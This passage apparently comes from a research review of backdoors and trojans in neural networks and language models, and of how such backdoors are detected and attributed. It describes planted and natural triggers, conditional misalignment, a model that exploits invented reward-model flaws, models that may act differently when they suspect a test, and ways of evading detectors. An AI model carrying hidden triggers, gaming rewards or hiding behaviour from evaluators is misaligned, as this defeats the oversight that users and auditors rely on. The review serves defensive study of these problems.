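human(τ(x)) = human(x)

This means a person would still see the same thing in the altered input. It excludes, for example, covering a stop sign with a picture of a speed-limit sign, because "speed limit" would then be a reasonable answer. Tao and colleagues deliberately set no condition on where the response came from, by analogy with software vulnerabilities, which developers sometimes plant but more often create by mistake. They traced the natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data. Retraining removed them and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

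The analogy with software could equally support a different name, since programmers call an accidental weakness a vulnerability, and Karger and Schell used "trap door" only for code that somebody had planted. Goldwasser and colleagues also point out that only people who know the secret key can use their backdoors, while anyone might exploit a natural weakness. They add that the planted version needs a much smaller change to the input. For an input of n numbers, the change is about n^ε for some small ε, compared with about √n for a natural weakness. With a million numbers and an ε of 0.1, that is about 4 compared with 1,000.

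These differences don't hold for backdoors in general. Anyone with a yellow sticker can trigger the backdoor that Gu and colleagues planted in their road-sign network, and the natural patch that Tao and colleagues found was smaller than the planted one.

### Triggers and features

If natural and planted backdoors behave alike, an inspector might hope to tell them apart by examining the training data. Khaddaj and colleagues reach their conclusion, that this is impossible without further assumptions, in five steps:

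1. A feature is any property that an input either has or lacks, such as whether a photograph contains cat ears. Whether it contains an attacker's red square is a feature in the same sense.
2. Many defences treat planted examples as outliers. This works in classical statistics, where people know roughly how the untampered data should look. Nobody has such a description of photographs, and honest collections also contain rare things.
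3. An attacker can choose a rare feature that looks entirely natural and can leave the labels correct, as in their experiment with cats in hats.
4. Natural features can work as triggers, as the tennis ball did. Other researchers found that adding antlers made a network more likely to answer "deer".
5. The same training data could therefore come from an attacker or from somebody who happened to photograph cats in hats. A method that sees only the data has to reach the same verdict in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

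Defences can work, but each relies on an assumption about the data or the attack. Some assume that the trigger is small, for instance, and others that planted examples look different from ordinary ones inside the network. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose to assume that the trigger is the *strongest* feature in the data. Let g(k) be how well the network does, on average, on examples with a certain feature when its training set contains exactly k examples of that feature. The feature's strength is the effect of adding one more:

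s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

One more photograph of a rare dog breed helps a network recognise that breed, so the breed is a strong feature, whereas one more photograph with grass in it makes little difference. The assumption is that the trigger is stronger, by some margin δ, than any other feature that appears in the same number of examples. The argument for this is that the network gives the attacker's answer with all the planted examples but not without them, so its response must rise steeply somewhere in between.

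They tested the idea on eight attacks using the CIFAR-10 photographs. For each attack, they trained 100,000 networks on random parts of the data to estimate how each example affected the networks' answers on other examples. They then removed the examples with the highest scores, usually the top 10%, and trained a new network on the rest. Accuracy on images with the trigger ranged from 10.7% to 75.6% before the removal and from 83.1% to 85.1% after it. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

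In one of the eight cases, the assumption failed at first. The attacker had altered 5% of the training set, so a random half of the data already contained more than enough planted examples. Adding one more made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Using 30% of the data instead of half solved the problem. Khaddaj and colleagues could diagnose the failure because they knew which examples they had planted, which an ordinary owner would not know.

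All eight tests included an attacker. On clean data, the same procedure would still rank the examples and remove those with the highest scores. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that a natural feature stronger than the planted trigger would itself make a better trigger, so a defence has no reason to prefer finding the planted one. This is sensible for an owner who wants a safer network, but it doesn't help an investigator find out whether anyone tampered with the data, because the procedure assumes from the start that someone did.

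### An attack that inserts nothing

The natural backdoors above make a network give wrong answers at its own task. *Everyone's a little bit racist* (Cerreta and Costa, 2026) describes Backdoor-as-a-Service, a way to make an untouched network do a different task. The attacker cannot see or change the network's data or weights, and can only submit images and read the results, like any customer. A program called a wrapper alters each image before submitting it and assigns a new meaning to the network's answer.

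In their first demonstration, the attacker wanted to use a network that recognised handwritten digits to tell the letter A from the letter B. The attacker chose the answer 4 to stand for A and 8 for B. A search program generated masks, which are patterns that lighten or darken parts of an image, and over many rounds kept the ones that worked best and varied them. With the best mask, the network sorted 96.5% of 2,000 new letters correctly.

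The second demonstration used a commercial network that detects pornographic or violent images. Cerreta and Costa submitted masked photographs of faces and used the network's two outputs, "normal" and "not safe for work", to sort people into groups. Random guessing would have been right half the time.

| Hidden task | Accuracy in three attempts |
|---|---|
| Black or white | 73%, 84% and 86% |
| Aged up to 25, or older | 64%, 64% and 65% |
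| Male or female | 64%, 66% and 66% |

Cerreta and Costa attribute these results to associations the network had already learned. In all 12 runs on their first task, the masks made the network label white faces as unsafe. If both directions were equally likely and the runs were independent, all 12 would go the same way only about once in 2,000 times. Cerreta and Costa suggest that the training data may have over-represented unsafe images of white people, but say the runs are not enough to establish this.

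The experiment shows that someone can make the network perform the second task without inserting anything into it, but it is less clear that the network contained a hidden function beforehand. The digit network had never learned letters, and the mask presumably made an A look more like a 4. Only the wrapper's operator gives the answer its second meaning, so the trojan, if there is one, consists of the network and the wrapper together. The classifier is still being used for a job that its owner doesn't know about and never approved. Finding one mask can take about 26 million queries, which a service that monitors or limits queries might notice.

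### Rules that nobody wrote

A language model can learn a much wider range of behaviour than a classifier, and it often applies what it learns to subjects its training examples never mentioned. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues used this to create an "inductive backdoor". Training examples dated 2027 came with Israeli content, while those dated 2024 to 2026 came with randomly chosen dishes from other countries. After training, the model favoured Israel's Mossad when a question about the world's best intelligence agency carried a date in May 2027, although the training task had nothing to do with intelligence agencies.

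Mahmoud and colleagues repeated this with Qwen3-8B, a model with about eight billion weights. They had already identified five patterns of internal activity that helped control several ordinary backdoors, but these had no reliable effect on the inductive one. Only two other patterns reliably affected it, and both were specific to Hebrew text and subjects related to Israel. They conclude that an inductive backdoor is a narrow association between ideas, whereas the ordinary ones switch the model into a general mode of misbehaviour. This conclusion is tentative because they tested only one inductive backdoor in one model.

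Somebody designed the training data, so the experiment does not produce a trojan without an inserter. It shows that the hidden function can extend well beyond anything the inserter wrote. The same data could also arise without anyone intending to plant a trojan, for example if a cookery website devoted a year to Israeli food. A model trained on that website might learn the same rule, though this is a conjecture.

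*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes something closer to a trigger that nobody chose. It builds on an earlier finding, called emergent misalignment, that a model trained to write insecure code without warning its users may also begin to praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Dubiński and colleagues found that when developers mix in harmless examples, or train the model on them afterwards, the misbehaviour often remains, but only in contexts that resemble the harmful examples, so the model can appear cured.

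In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when the user was bored on a fishing trip. In another, they trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to standard test questions were harmful, but 25% were harmful when the instructions asked for answers as Python strings, which are pieces of text inside a program. Some models still misbehaved in response to such cues after further training on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations.

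The researchers put the harmful examples into the data, but training, not the researchers, produced the rules by which fishing trips or Python strings trigger Nazi sympathies. Dubiński and colleagues infer that a commercial model might acquire similar rules if a few harmful examples entered its data by accident, and that standard tests might then find nothing wrong. They describe their experiments as small and artificial, so their claim about commercial models is a prediction.

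The evidence is firmer for milder effects in models that people use. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports that leading models learn unintended patterns from coincidences in their data. Developers assemble the data for the later stages of training from many sources, and the format of a question may coincide with a certain kind of answer. For instance, if many examples teach a model to reject false claims, it may begin to reject true ones. Removing some of those examples, or adding others in which the model accepts true claims, reduced the problem. This establishes that unplanned triggers occur, but most people would call a model that wrongly disputes a fact faulty rather than a trojan.

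### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive subjects

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, describes a case that is harder to classify. CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1 on 50 programming tasks. It added phrases to the instructions that described who the code was for but were irrelevant to the task, such as "run by Uyghurs" or "based in Tibet". It ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the instructions, one of which had no added phrase. Another language model rated how secure the code was. A person checked 85 of these ratings and found that the rating model had identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

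Without any added phrase, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports 16% for a Western open model. When the instructions said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though it is closer to 43%, or 8.2 percentage points.

Each version of the instructions produced 250 answers, so these rates amount to 68 vulnerable answers compared with about 48. A gap of that size could occasionally arise by chance, since about six of 120 comparisons would pass the usual 5% significance test even if no phrase had any effect. The wider pattern is better evidence than this one figure, because CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code for phrases about the Falun Gong and Uyghurs, which are predictably sensitive subjects in China.

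CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to explain the result, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training the model to comply may have led it to associate certain groups with something negative. The insecure code would then be an accidental case of emergent misalignment. The difference in the rate of insecure code is established, but nobody has confirmed this explanation for it.

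A separate finding is more clearly connected to the company's choices. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for the Falun Gong 45% of the time, sometimes after planning the task in detail. CrowdStrike ran the published weights directly, without the filters of DeepSeek's app, so the model itself must have learned to refuse. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that DeepSeek-R1 departed from other models on 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China, but not on 100 about American politics. The version hosted by Amazon did not depart from them on either set. The study supports the idea that the model treats these subjects differently, but it did not test code, so it does not explain the security flaws.

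Under Nagle's standard, the insecure code makes DeepSeek-R1 a trojan only if somebody meant the model to write it. Under Whalley's, the answer depends on what a Uyghur organisation would have thought, and such an organisation would surely not have approved of weaker code. It is hard to say whether writing that code counts as doing something else or as doing the accepted job badly. Code that was insecure for everyone would be poor work, but a weakness that depends on who the customer is looks more like an additional function.

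### Behaving differently when unobserved

A model might learn to behave well when somebody is evaluating it and differently when nobody is. In the notation for language-model triggers, V(x) would be 1 only when the model detected no sign of a test. A tester would then have almost no chance of activating the trigger, however many tests they ran. Researchers planted the hidden functions in the *Sleeper Agents* models, but this behaviour would arise from training without anyone intending it.

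Research has already established some of the hypothesis's premises. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open models it examined represented evaluation and ordinary use differently at some layers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports a comparison by the UK's AI Security Institute, which asked two versions of Claude after each conversation whether it had been a test. Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, but Opus 4.6 mentioned the possibility unprompted less often (2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5). Someone reading Opus 4.6's output would therefore have had fewer clues that it could recognise a test.

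There is also evidence that models behave differently when they see signs of a test. *Value Leakage* (2026) studied a silent bias in which models' own values affected their answers to a betting question that mentioned a donation. Telling the models that the prompt was part of an evaluation reduced the bias in almost all of them. Without that note, however, most showed little sign of suspecting a test, so the experiment doesn't show that they normally hide the bias from testers. The note might simply have made them more careful.

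Nobody has established that a model has developed a lasting hidden policy for when it is unobserved. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) suggests that in some apparent cases the model is instead playing along with what researchers seem to expect. The models in that study put the probability that they were being evaluated at between 15% and 55%, even when the instructions described a real deployment. Bad behaviour in such an experiment is therefore weak evidence of what a model does when it detects no test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) adds that a model may behave worse in a simulation because its actions there have no real consequences, so a test can overestimate a danger as well as underestimate it.

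If a model did develop such a policy, the policy would meet all four conditions for a trojan. Nagle's definition would exclude it because nobody put it there deliberately, but the model might be as dangerous as one an attacker had altered.

### Blame and protection

These definitions disagree partly because people use them for different purposes. Assigning blame requires knowing about intent. If CrowdStrike's explanation is right, it would be unfair to accuse DeepSeek of sabotaging code for Uyghurs, though the company might still be at fault for careless training. Intent also affects what an investigator should do next, since a person who planted one hidden function may have planted others. Nagle's restriction and the similar requirement in the definition of a secret loyalty are useful for these purposes.

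Requiring that someone planted the trojan makes it harder to protect users. An organisation that receives insecure code needs to know about it whatever the cause, and an owner who waits for proof of intent may wait indefinitely, because the evidence is in somebody's mind or in training records the owner can't see. Scanners built to find planted backdoors also missed most of the natural ones that Tao and colleagues found.

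However, Tao and colleagues found a natural backdoor in every network they examined. If a definition ignored intent and counted all of these backdoors, every one of those networks would be a trojan, and the label would not help a buyer choose between them. The buyer would also need to ask how easily somebody could trigger the behaviour and how much harm would follow. A patch that makes a holiday photo sorter mistake a dog for a cat matters little, but the same kind of patch could let a stranger in if the network controls a door.

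The two purposes can require different evidence, as the honest vendor's network at the start of this section shows. Its owner should stop relying on it as soon as it lets the spy in, without waiting to find out why. Before accusing the vendor, the owner would need evidence about how the vendor trained it.

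## How a suspected trojan is confirmed

Before the owner of the access-control network accuses anyone, someone has to establish that the network has a hidden function. Watching a program copy itself proves it is a virus, but no such test exists for a trojan, because someone still has to judge whether its users would have approved of what it does.

### Putting it to a vote

In 1999, organisations that tested antivirus products had to confirm suspected trojans because they needed collections of genuine ones. West Coast Labs, which certified security products, got its samples from the antivirus companies. *Testing Times for Trojans* reports that the laboratory confirmed each sample by analysing or running it, and found that the names antivirus products gave a file were often a good guide to what it did. The laboratory left out borderline cases, so it tested the products on clear-cut trojans,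 largely supplied by the products' own makers.

The International Computer Security Association (ICSA) planned to involve more people in deciding whether a program was malware. A board drawn from the association, other businesses, universities and antivirus companies would oversee a larger group from the same backgrounds. Each member would examine a program and vote "definitely malware", "definitely not malware" or "can't tell". If the group was split, a weighted count of the votes would decide.

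Whalley compared the plan to trial by jury and thought it should be one of the best systems available, given how subjective the definition of a trojan is. He also expected difficulties, because the members would work on it only part-time, compiled programs take a long time to analyse, and few people had the skill. Members could save time by running each program instead, but the result would depend on the machine. A program that steals AOL passwords may do nothing on a computer without AOL's software, and a member who saw nothing happen might vote "definitely not".

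He recommended that testers record what each sample does, why they consider it malicious and how they reached that decision. They should show this record to the antivirus companies and to readers of the results, and keep every earlier version of the collection. The verdicts would still be judgements, but others could challenge them and get mistakes corrected.

Experts can examine a program and still reach the wrong verdict, as McAfee did with the harmless program GHOST. A computer security team at the US Department of Energy dismissed the warnings about GHOST as an urban legend. Gordon and Chess report that one person in McAfee's support forum still called it a trojan, while another quoted the department's statement to customers. Anyone who read the code could confirm that GHOST had extra pictures for Friday the 13th, but could not learn from it whether users would object.

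Some verdicts were careless. In July 1998, Gordon and Chess found an antivirus company describing "The Free AOL Trojan" as a common virus that infected program files. In the same entry, the company gave the trojan's length as 0 bytes and said that it did not infect files.

### Planting the trojans first

Machine-learning researchers usually don't need a vote, because they make the trojans themselves. They train some networks normally and others with a trigger and a payload, and keep a list of which is which. They then run a detector on the networks without giving it the list, and count its correct answers. Nobody has to judge what a user would have approved of, because the researchers already know which networks they trained to have a trojan.

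The label is more informative for trojaned networks than for clean ones. "Clean" means only that the researchers planted no trojan, so the network may still have a natural trigger. If a detector finds one, the researchers have to count it as a false alarm, even though the network's owner might want to know about it. The researchers also choose which triggers and payloads to plant, so the detector's score applies to the kinds of trojan they thought of.

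The largest project of this type was TrojAI, which the US government's Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) ran from 2020. The toolkit mentioned earlier has the same name. TrojAI focused on buyers who receive a finished model and have little or no access to its training data. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) count 19,264 models made for the programme, about half of them with trojans. The models ranged from networks with a few small layers to language models with up to 9 billion weights.

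A network that often mistakes one sign for another looks much like a network with a trojan, and early detectors frequently confused the two. To keep trojans distinct from ordinary faults, the builders tried to make every model accurate and resistant to small, deliberately misleading changes in its input. They set aside another 28,235 models that were either not accurate enough or surplus. This made the test fairer, but a buyer's models have not been through the same selection.

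### How TrojAI scored the detectors

TrojAI divided its work into rounds, each with its own kind of model. In a typical round, the US standards agency NIST published some of the models with their labels, so that teams could develop detectors, and kept the rest secret. Each team submitted its detector as a program, which NIST ran on its own computers, with no internet connection, before returning the score. NIST didn't release the secret models even without labels, because people might have worked out the labels by hand, and the aim was an automatic detector.

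For each model, a detector gives a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning that a trojan is more likely. TrojAI's main measure of these scores became the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, which is equivalent to the following probability (a tie counts as half):

AUC = P[a random trojaned model scores higher than a random clean one]

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) gives the usual range of AUC as 0.5, for no separation between trojaned and clean models, to 1.0, for perfect separation. If two trojaned models score 0.9 and 0.6, and two clean ones score 0.7 and 0.1, the trojaned model has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of one trojaned and one clean model, so the AUC is 0.75.

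TrojAI originally used cross-entropy, which also measures how well calibrated a detector's probabilities are. If a clean model receives a score of s, the penalty is −ln(1 − s), which is 2.3 for a score of 0.9, 6.9 for 0.999, and infinite for 1. Teams learned to avoid extreme scores and spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities, which didn't help them distinguish trojaned models from clean ones. AUC removes that incentive. However, it doesn't set the score above which the detector raises an alarm, so a buyer can't use it to predict how many false alarms to expect.

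The next table gives the best AUC in each round among three teams that mostly worked by reconstructing triggers.

| Kind of model | Number of rounds | Best AUC in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 5 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Models for language tasks such as rating reviews | 5 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Models that locate objects in images | 2 | 0.93 and 0.96 |
| Agents that move through a simulated world | 2 | 1.00 in both |
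| Detectors of malicious Android apps | 1 | 0.99 |
| Detectors of malicious network traffic | 1 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 |

The perfect score for large language models comes from only 12 secret models. If six of them had trojans, a detector that guessed at random would rank them perfectly about once in 924 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But a detector with 95% accuracy would also get all 12 right more than half the time.

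The trojans in that round were also easy to find. Each one paired a fixed phrase with a fixed reply, and the models had practically memorised both. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and the altered model completed the phrase whenever a text contained the word "mercury". In a later round the builders made the payload less rigid. The model answered the user's question properly and then advertised an invented product, often one related to the question.

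### Performance on unfamiliar trojans

Reese and colleagues took detectors from three image-classification rounds, held between August 2020 and February 2021, and tested how well they worked on models from the other rounds. One team built its detector for the December round, and it did well on that round's models but badly on those from the other two. Another team's detectors generalised better with each round, and some of its last ones also did well on the August models.

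The February round showed a similar weakness. Several detectors did much better on the published models than on the secret ones, which suggests that they had partly learned the peculiarities of the published models. NIST had kept a third set in reserve in case teams gradually fitted their detectors to the secret models through repeated submissions. The detectors did about as well on this set as on the other secret models, so teams had not fitted them in this way.

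Across the programme, detectors worked fairly well despite changes in a network's architecture or data source. They were much more sensitive to how long and how fast the network was trained, how accurate it was and what the trigger looked like. A buyer often doesn't know the training settings and never knows the trigger. NIST warned on the results page that the scores applied only to the specific dataset and did not indicate a detector's general performance.

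One team got better results with a detector for trojaned agents in a simulated world with lava in it. An ordinary agent's calculations contain a strong negative response to the lava, which was missing in the trojaned agent the team examined. The detector used such differences in how agents respond to what they observe. It reached an AUC of 0.99 in the first set of worlds and, without adjustment, 0.98 in a second set. It probably helped that the detector didn't depend on a particular trigger.

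### Reconstructing a trigger

The best-known way to search for a trigger is Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues published in 2019. It relies on a difference in effort. To make a clean network call every road sign a speed-limit sign, somebody would normally have to cover much of each picture. If the network has a trojan, a small sticker is enough. For a network that recognises road signs, the search goes as follows:

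1. Choose one of the network's possible answers, t, such as "speed limit".
2. Take some ordinary pictures of other signs and paste the same patch onto all of them. If x is a picture, p is the pattern on the patch and m states how much of each point the patch covers, the altered picture is x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p.
3. Adjust m and p in many small steps to reduce the sum error(f(x′), t) + λ·size(m), averaged over the pictures. The first part rewards patches that produce the answer t, and the second rewards small ones. The number λ sets the balance between them.
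4. Repeat the search for every other answer.
5. Compare the sizes of the finished patches. If one is far smaller than the rest, treat it as a possible trigger.

Suppose a network has ten possible answers and the search produces patches covering 96, 101, 104, 108, 110, 112, 115, 119, 124 and 12 points. The median is 109, and the median distance from it is 7. The last patch stands out because it is 97 points below the median. The inspector can then paste that patch onto new pictures to check that it works. It may not look much like the attacker's sticker, since the search only looks for a patch with the same effect.

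Searching once for every answer is slow. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) puts the time for a network with 250 possible answers at more than eight days. TrojAI's teams found several ways to reduce the work. One program, K-Arm, spends most of its time on the answers for which the patch is shrinking fastest, and took 62% to 99% less time than two well-known scanners. Searching was even slower for networks that locate objects, because a trigger can affect any of many boxes in an image. In one round with such networks, TrojAI allowed ten minutes per model, but existing scanners needed 50 hours on average. ODSCAN, a scanner built for these networks, needed only a few hundred seconds.

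Text needs a different kind of search, because nobody can change a word slightly, as they can brighten a pixel in an image. The program PICCOLO inserts an imaginary word that is a mixture of all the words in the vocabulary, such as 40% one word and 3% another, and adjusts these shares in small steps. It then takes the words with the largest shares as candidates and checks whether the model reacts unusually strongly to any of them. PICCOLO doesn't try to recover the whole trigger. It reached an AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 language-processing models, half of them trojaned.

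For large language models, the most successful of TrojAI's methods, BAIT, searches for the payload instead. It assumes that the attacker has trained the model to give a fixed reply. Given the first word of that reply, the model is likely to produce the rest, even if the prompt doesn't contain the trigger. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as a first word after a set of ordinary prompts and follows the most likely continuations. If one remains very probable from start to finish, whatever the prompt, BAIT reports it as a suspected payload. On 125 language models, its average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods adapted to the task. It would probably be much less effective if the payload had no fixed wording, as with the code-writing model in *Sleeper Agents*.

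All these searches depend on what the investigator expects a trojan to look like. A search for small patches can miss a trigger that changes the colour of the whole image, so TrojAI's builders included some triggers of that kind. Reese and colleagues list other difficult cases: triggers that vary, triggers that resemble ordinary data, and several triggers for the same answer. One of the programme's own teams designed GRASP, a way of training trojans that got past gradual searches like the one Neural Cleanse uses. The theorems on undetectable backdoors make passing such a scan even weaker evidence that a network has no trojan.

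### Comparing internal activity

An inspector can also examine a network's activations, which are the outputs of its neurons for a particular input. One TrojAI team compared which neurons tended to be active together in clean and trojaned image classifiers. They found strong links between early and late layers in the trojaned ones, as if the trigger had a shortcut to the answer.

In a language model, one neuron may contribute to many unrelated ideas, which makes raw activations hard to interpret. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the activations into a longer list of numbers called features. For any given text most features are close to zero, and each tends to represent something more specific than a neuron does. Their comparison has five steps:

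1. Take a clean model and a copy of it with a backdoor, and give both the same prompts containing the trigger.
2. Record the activations of both models at one layer.
3. Convert them into features with the sparse autoencoder.
4. For each feature i, calculate the average difference between the copies, Δᵢ = average(zᵢ in the altered model − zᵢ in the clean one), where zᵢ is the value of the feature.
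5. Keep the ten features that changed most, repeat the process for other backdoors, and look for features that appear more than once.

Because both models receive the same text, the differences must come from the altered weights. Mahmoud and colleagues compared three backdoors in Qwen3-8B. One made the model comply with harmful requests, another made it refuse to work without a password, and the third made it add a threatening message. Five features were among the top ten for at least two of the backdoors.

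They then tested these features on four backdoors that had not been used to choose them. Suppressing one feature reduced the success rate by 96% for a backdoor that made the model misjudge the tone of a text, by 79% for one that gave unsafe advice when the prompt named a certain country, and by 44% for one that refused harmless requests. Amplifying another feature made the model misjudge tone on 89% of prompts with no trigger. These features therefore help cause the behaviour rather than merely accompany it. They had less influence on a backdoor made by editing the weights directly, where suppressing the most effective feature reduced success by only 42%.

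Mahmoud and colleagues also used the comparison to build a detector. They trained a small classifier on the features from a single backdoor, and it could then recognise triggered prompts for backdoors it had not encountered, better than classifiers based on raw activations or on changes in the weights. But the detector classifies prompts, not models, so it can flag a backdoor only when somebody uses the trigger. Finding the features also required a clean copy of the model and a known trigger, and an investigator with a suspicious model may have neither. Features already found in a public model might still help investigators check altered versions of it.

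### A search by people

In March 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which tested human investigators on a language model trained to pursue a hidden objective. Its objective was to give whatever answers would score highly with reward models, the programs that rate a language model's answers during training. The model had learned about a set of invented flaws in these programs and exploited them. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong.

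Four teams then had about three days to investigate the model, without knowing its objective or how Anthropic had trained it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. They examined the model's internal features, tried to provoke revealing behaviour and searched the data. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, as a customer would, and did not find the objective.

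One model and four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill or luck. But later work on secret loyalties also suggests that access matters, since auditors who could study only the models' behaviour failed there too. Unlike most inspectors, the teams in the Anthropic exercise were playing a game in which there was something to find, and they had the advantage that the training data described the invented flaws. Someone who spends three days on an ordinary model and finds nothing can't tell whether the search failed or the model is clean.

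### Whether somebody planted a reconstructed trigger

When a search finds a small patch that reliably changes a network's answer, the owner knows the network has this weakness, but the patch may be a natural trigger. TrojAI's detectors raised false alarms over natural triggers throughout the programme.

One of its teams wrote a program called Ex-Ray to separate natural patches from planted ones. Suppose a patch makes a network classify pictures of Alex as Brian. Ex-Ray first uses clean pictures to find the neurons that the network uses to tell the two men apart, then finds the neurons through which the patch has its effect. If the two groups largely overlap, the patch works by imitating a real difference between Alex and Brian, perhaps the shape of the nose, and Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. Otherwise, Ex-Ray classifies it as planted. Adding this check improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse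 by 25%, and that of another scanner by 17% to 41%.

Like other defences, Ex-Ray relies on an assumption that can fail. It might class Brian's glasses as a natural trigger even if an attacker had chosen them, or class a watermark as a planted trigger when it just happened to appear on most of the honest pictures of Brian. Better evidence of the cause would be altered pictures in the training data, a changed training program, or an earlier copy of the weights that lacks the response.

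### False alarms among released models

Some of the best recent figures for image classifiers come from DFBScanner, the program Yu and colleagues describe. It doesn't reconstruct triggers or measure activations, and needs only the weights of the network's last layer. That layer gives each possible answer i a score,

zᵢ = wᵢ · f(x) + bᵢ

where f(x) is the earlier layers' description of the image x, and wᵢ and bᵢ are the weights for that answer. To give "speed limit" the highest score whenever the sticker is present, training usually has to change the weights for that answer in some unusual way. It may raise their average, raise b, or stretch out one end of their distribution. DFBScanner measures several such irregularities and compares them with what is normal for clean networks.

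Yu and colleagues tested it on more than 5,000 backdoored models with 12 kinds of architecture and 20 types of trigger. It detected 97.17% of them and raised false alarms on 0.95% of clean models, taking about a millisecond per model. The other methods that work without data detected less than 65%. Yu and colleagues chose the irregularities after studying how existing attacks change the last layer, so a new attack might avoid them. In all their tests, the trigger affected every class of image. TrojAI included triggers that work on only one class, such as a sticker that affects only stop signs.

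Even if these rates held for every trojan, the chance that an alarm is correct would depend on how common trojans are. The table applies DFBScanner's rates to 100,000 models.

| Share of models with a trojan | Trojans detected | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 48,585 | 475 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 972 | 940 | 51% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 97 | 949 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 950 | 1% |

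About half the models in TrojAI had trojans, because its builders chose that share. None of these tests measures the share among models that people download or buy, and simply running a scanner over a public collection would not reveal it. DFBScanner, for example, would flag almost exactly 1% of the image classifiers on a website even if none had trojans, because of its false alarms.
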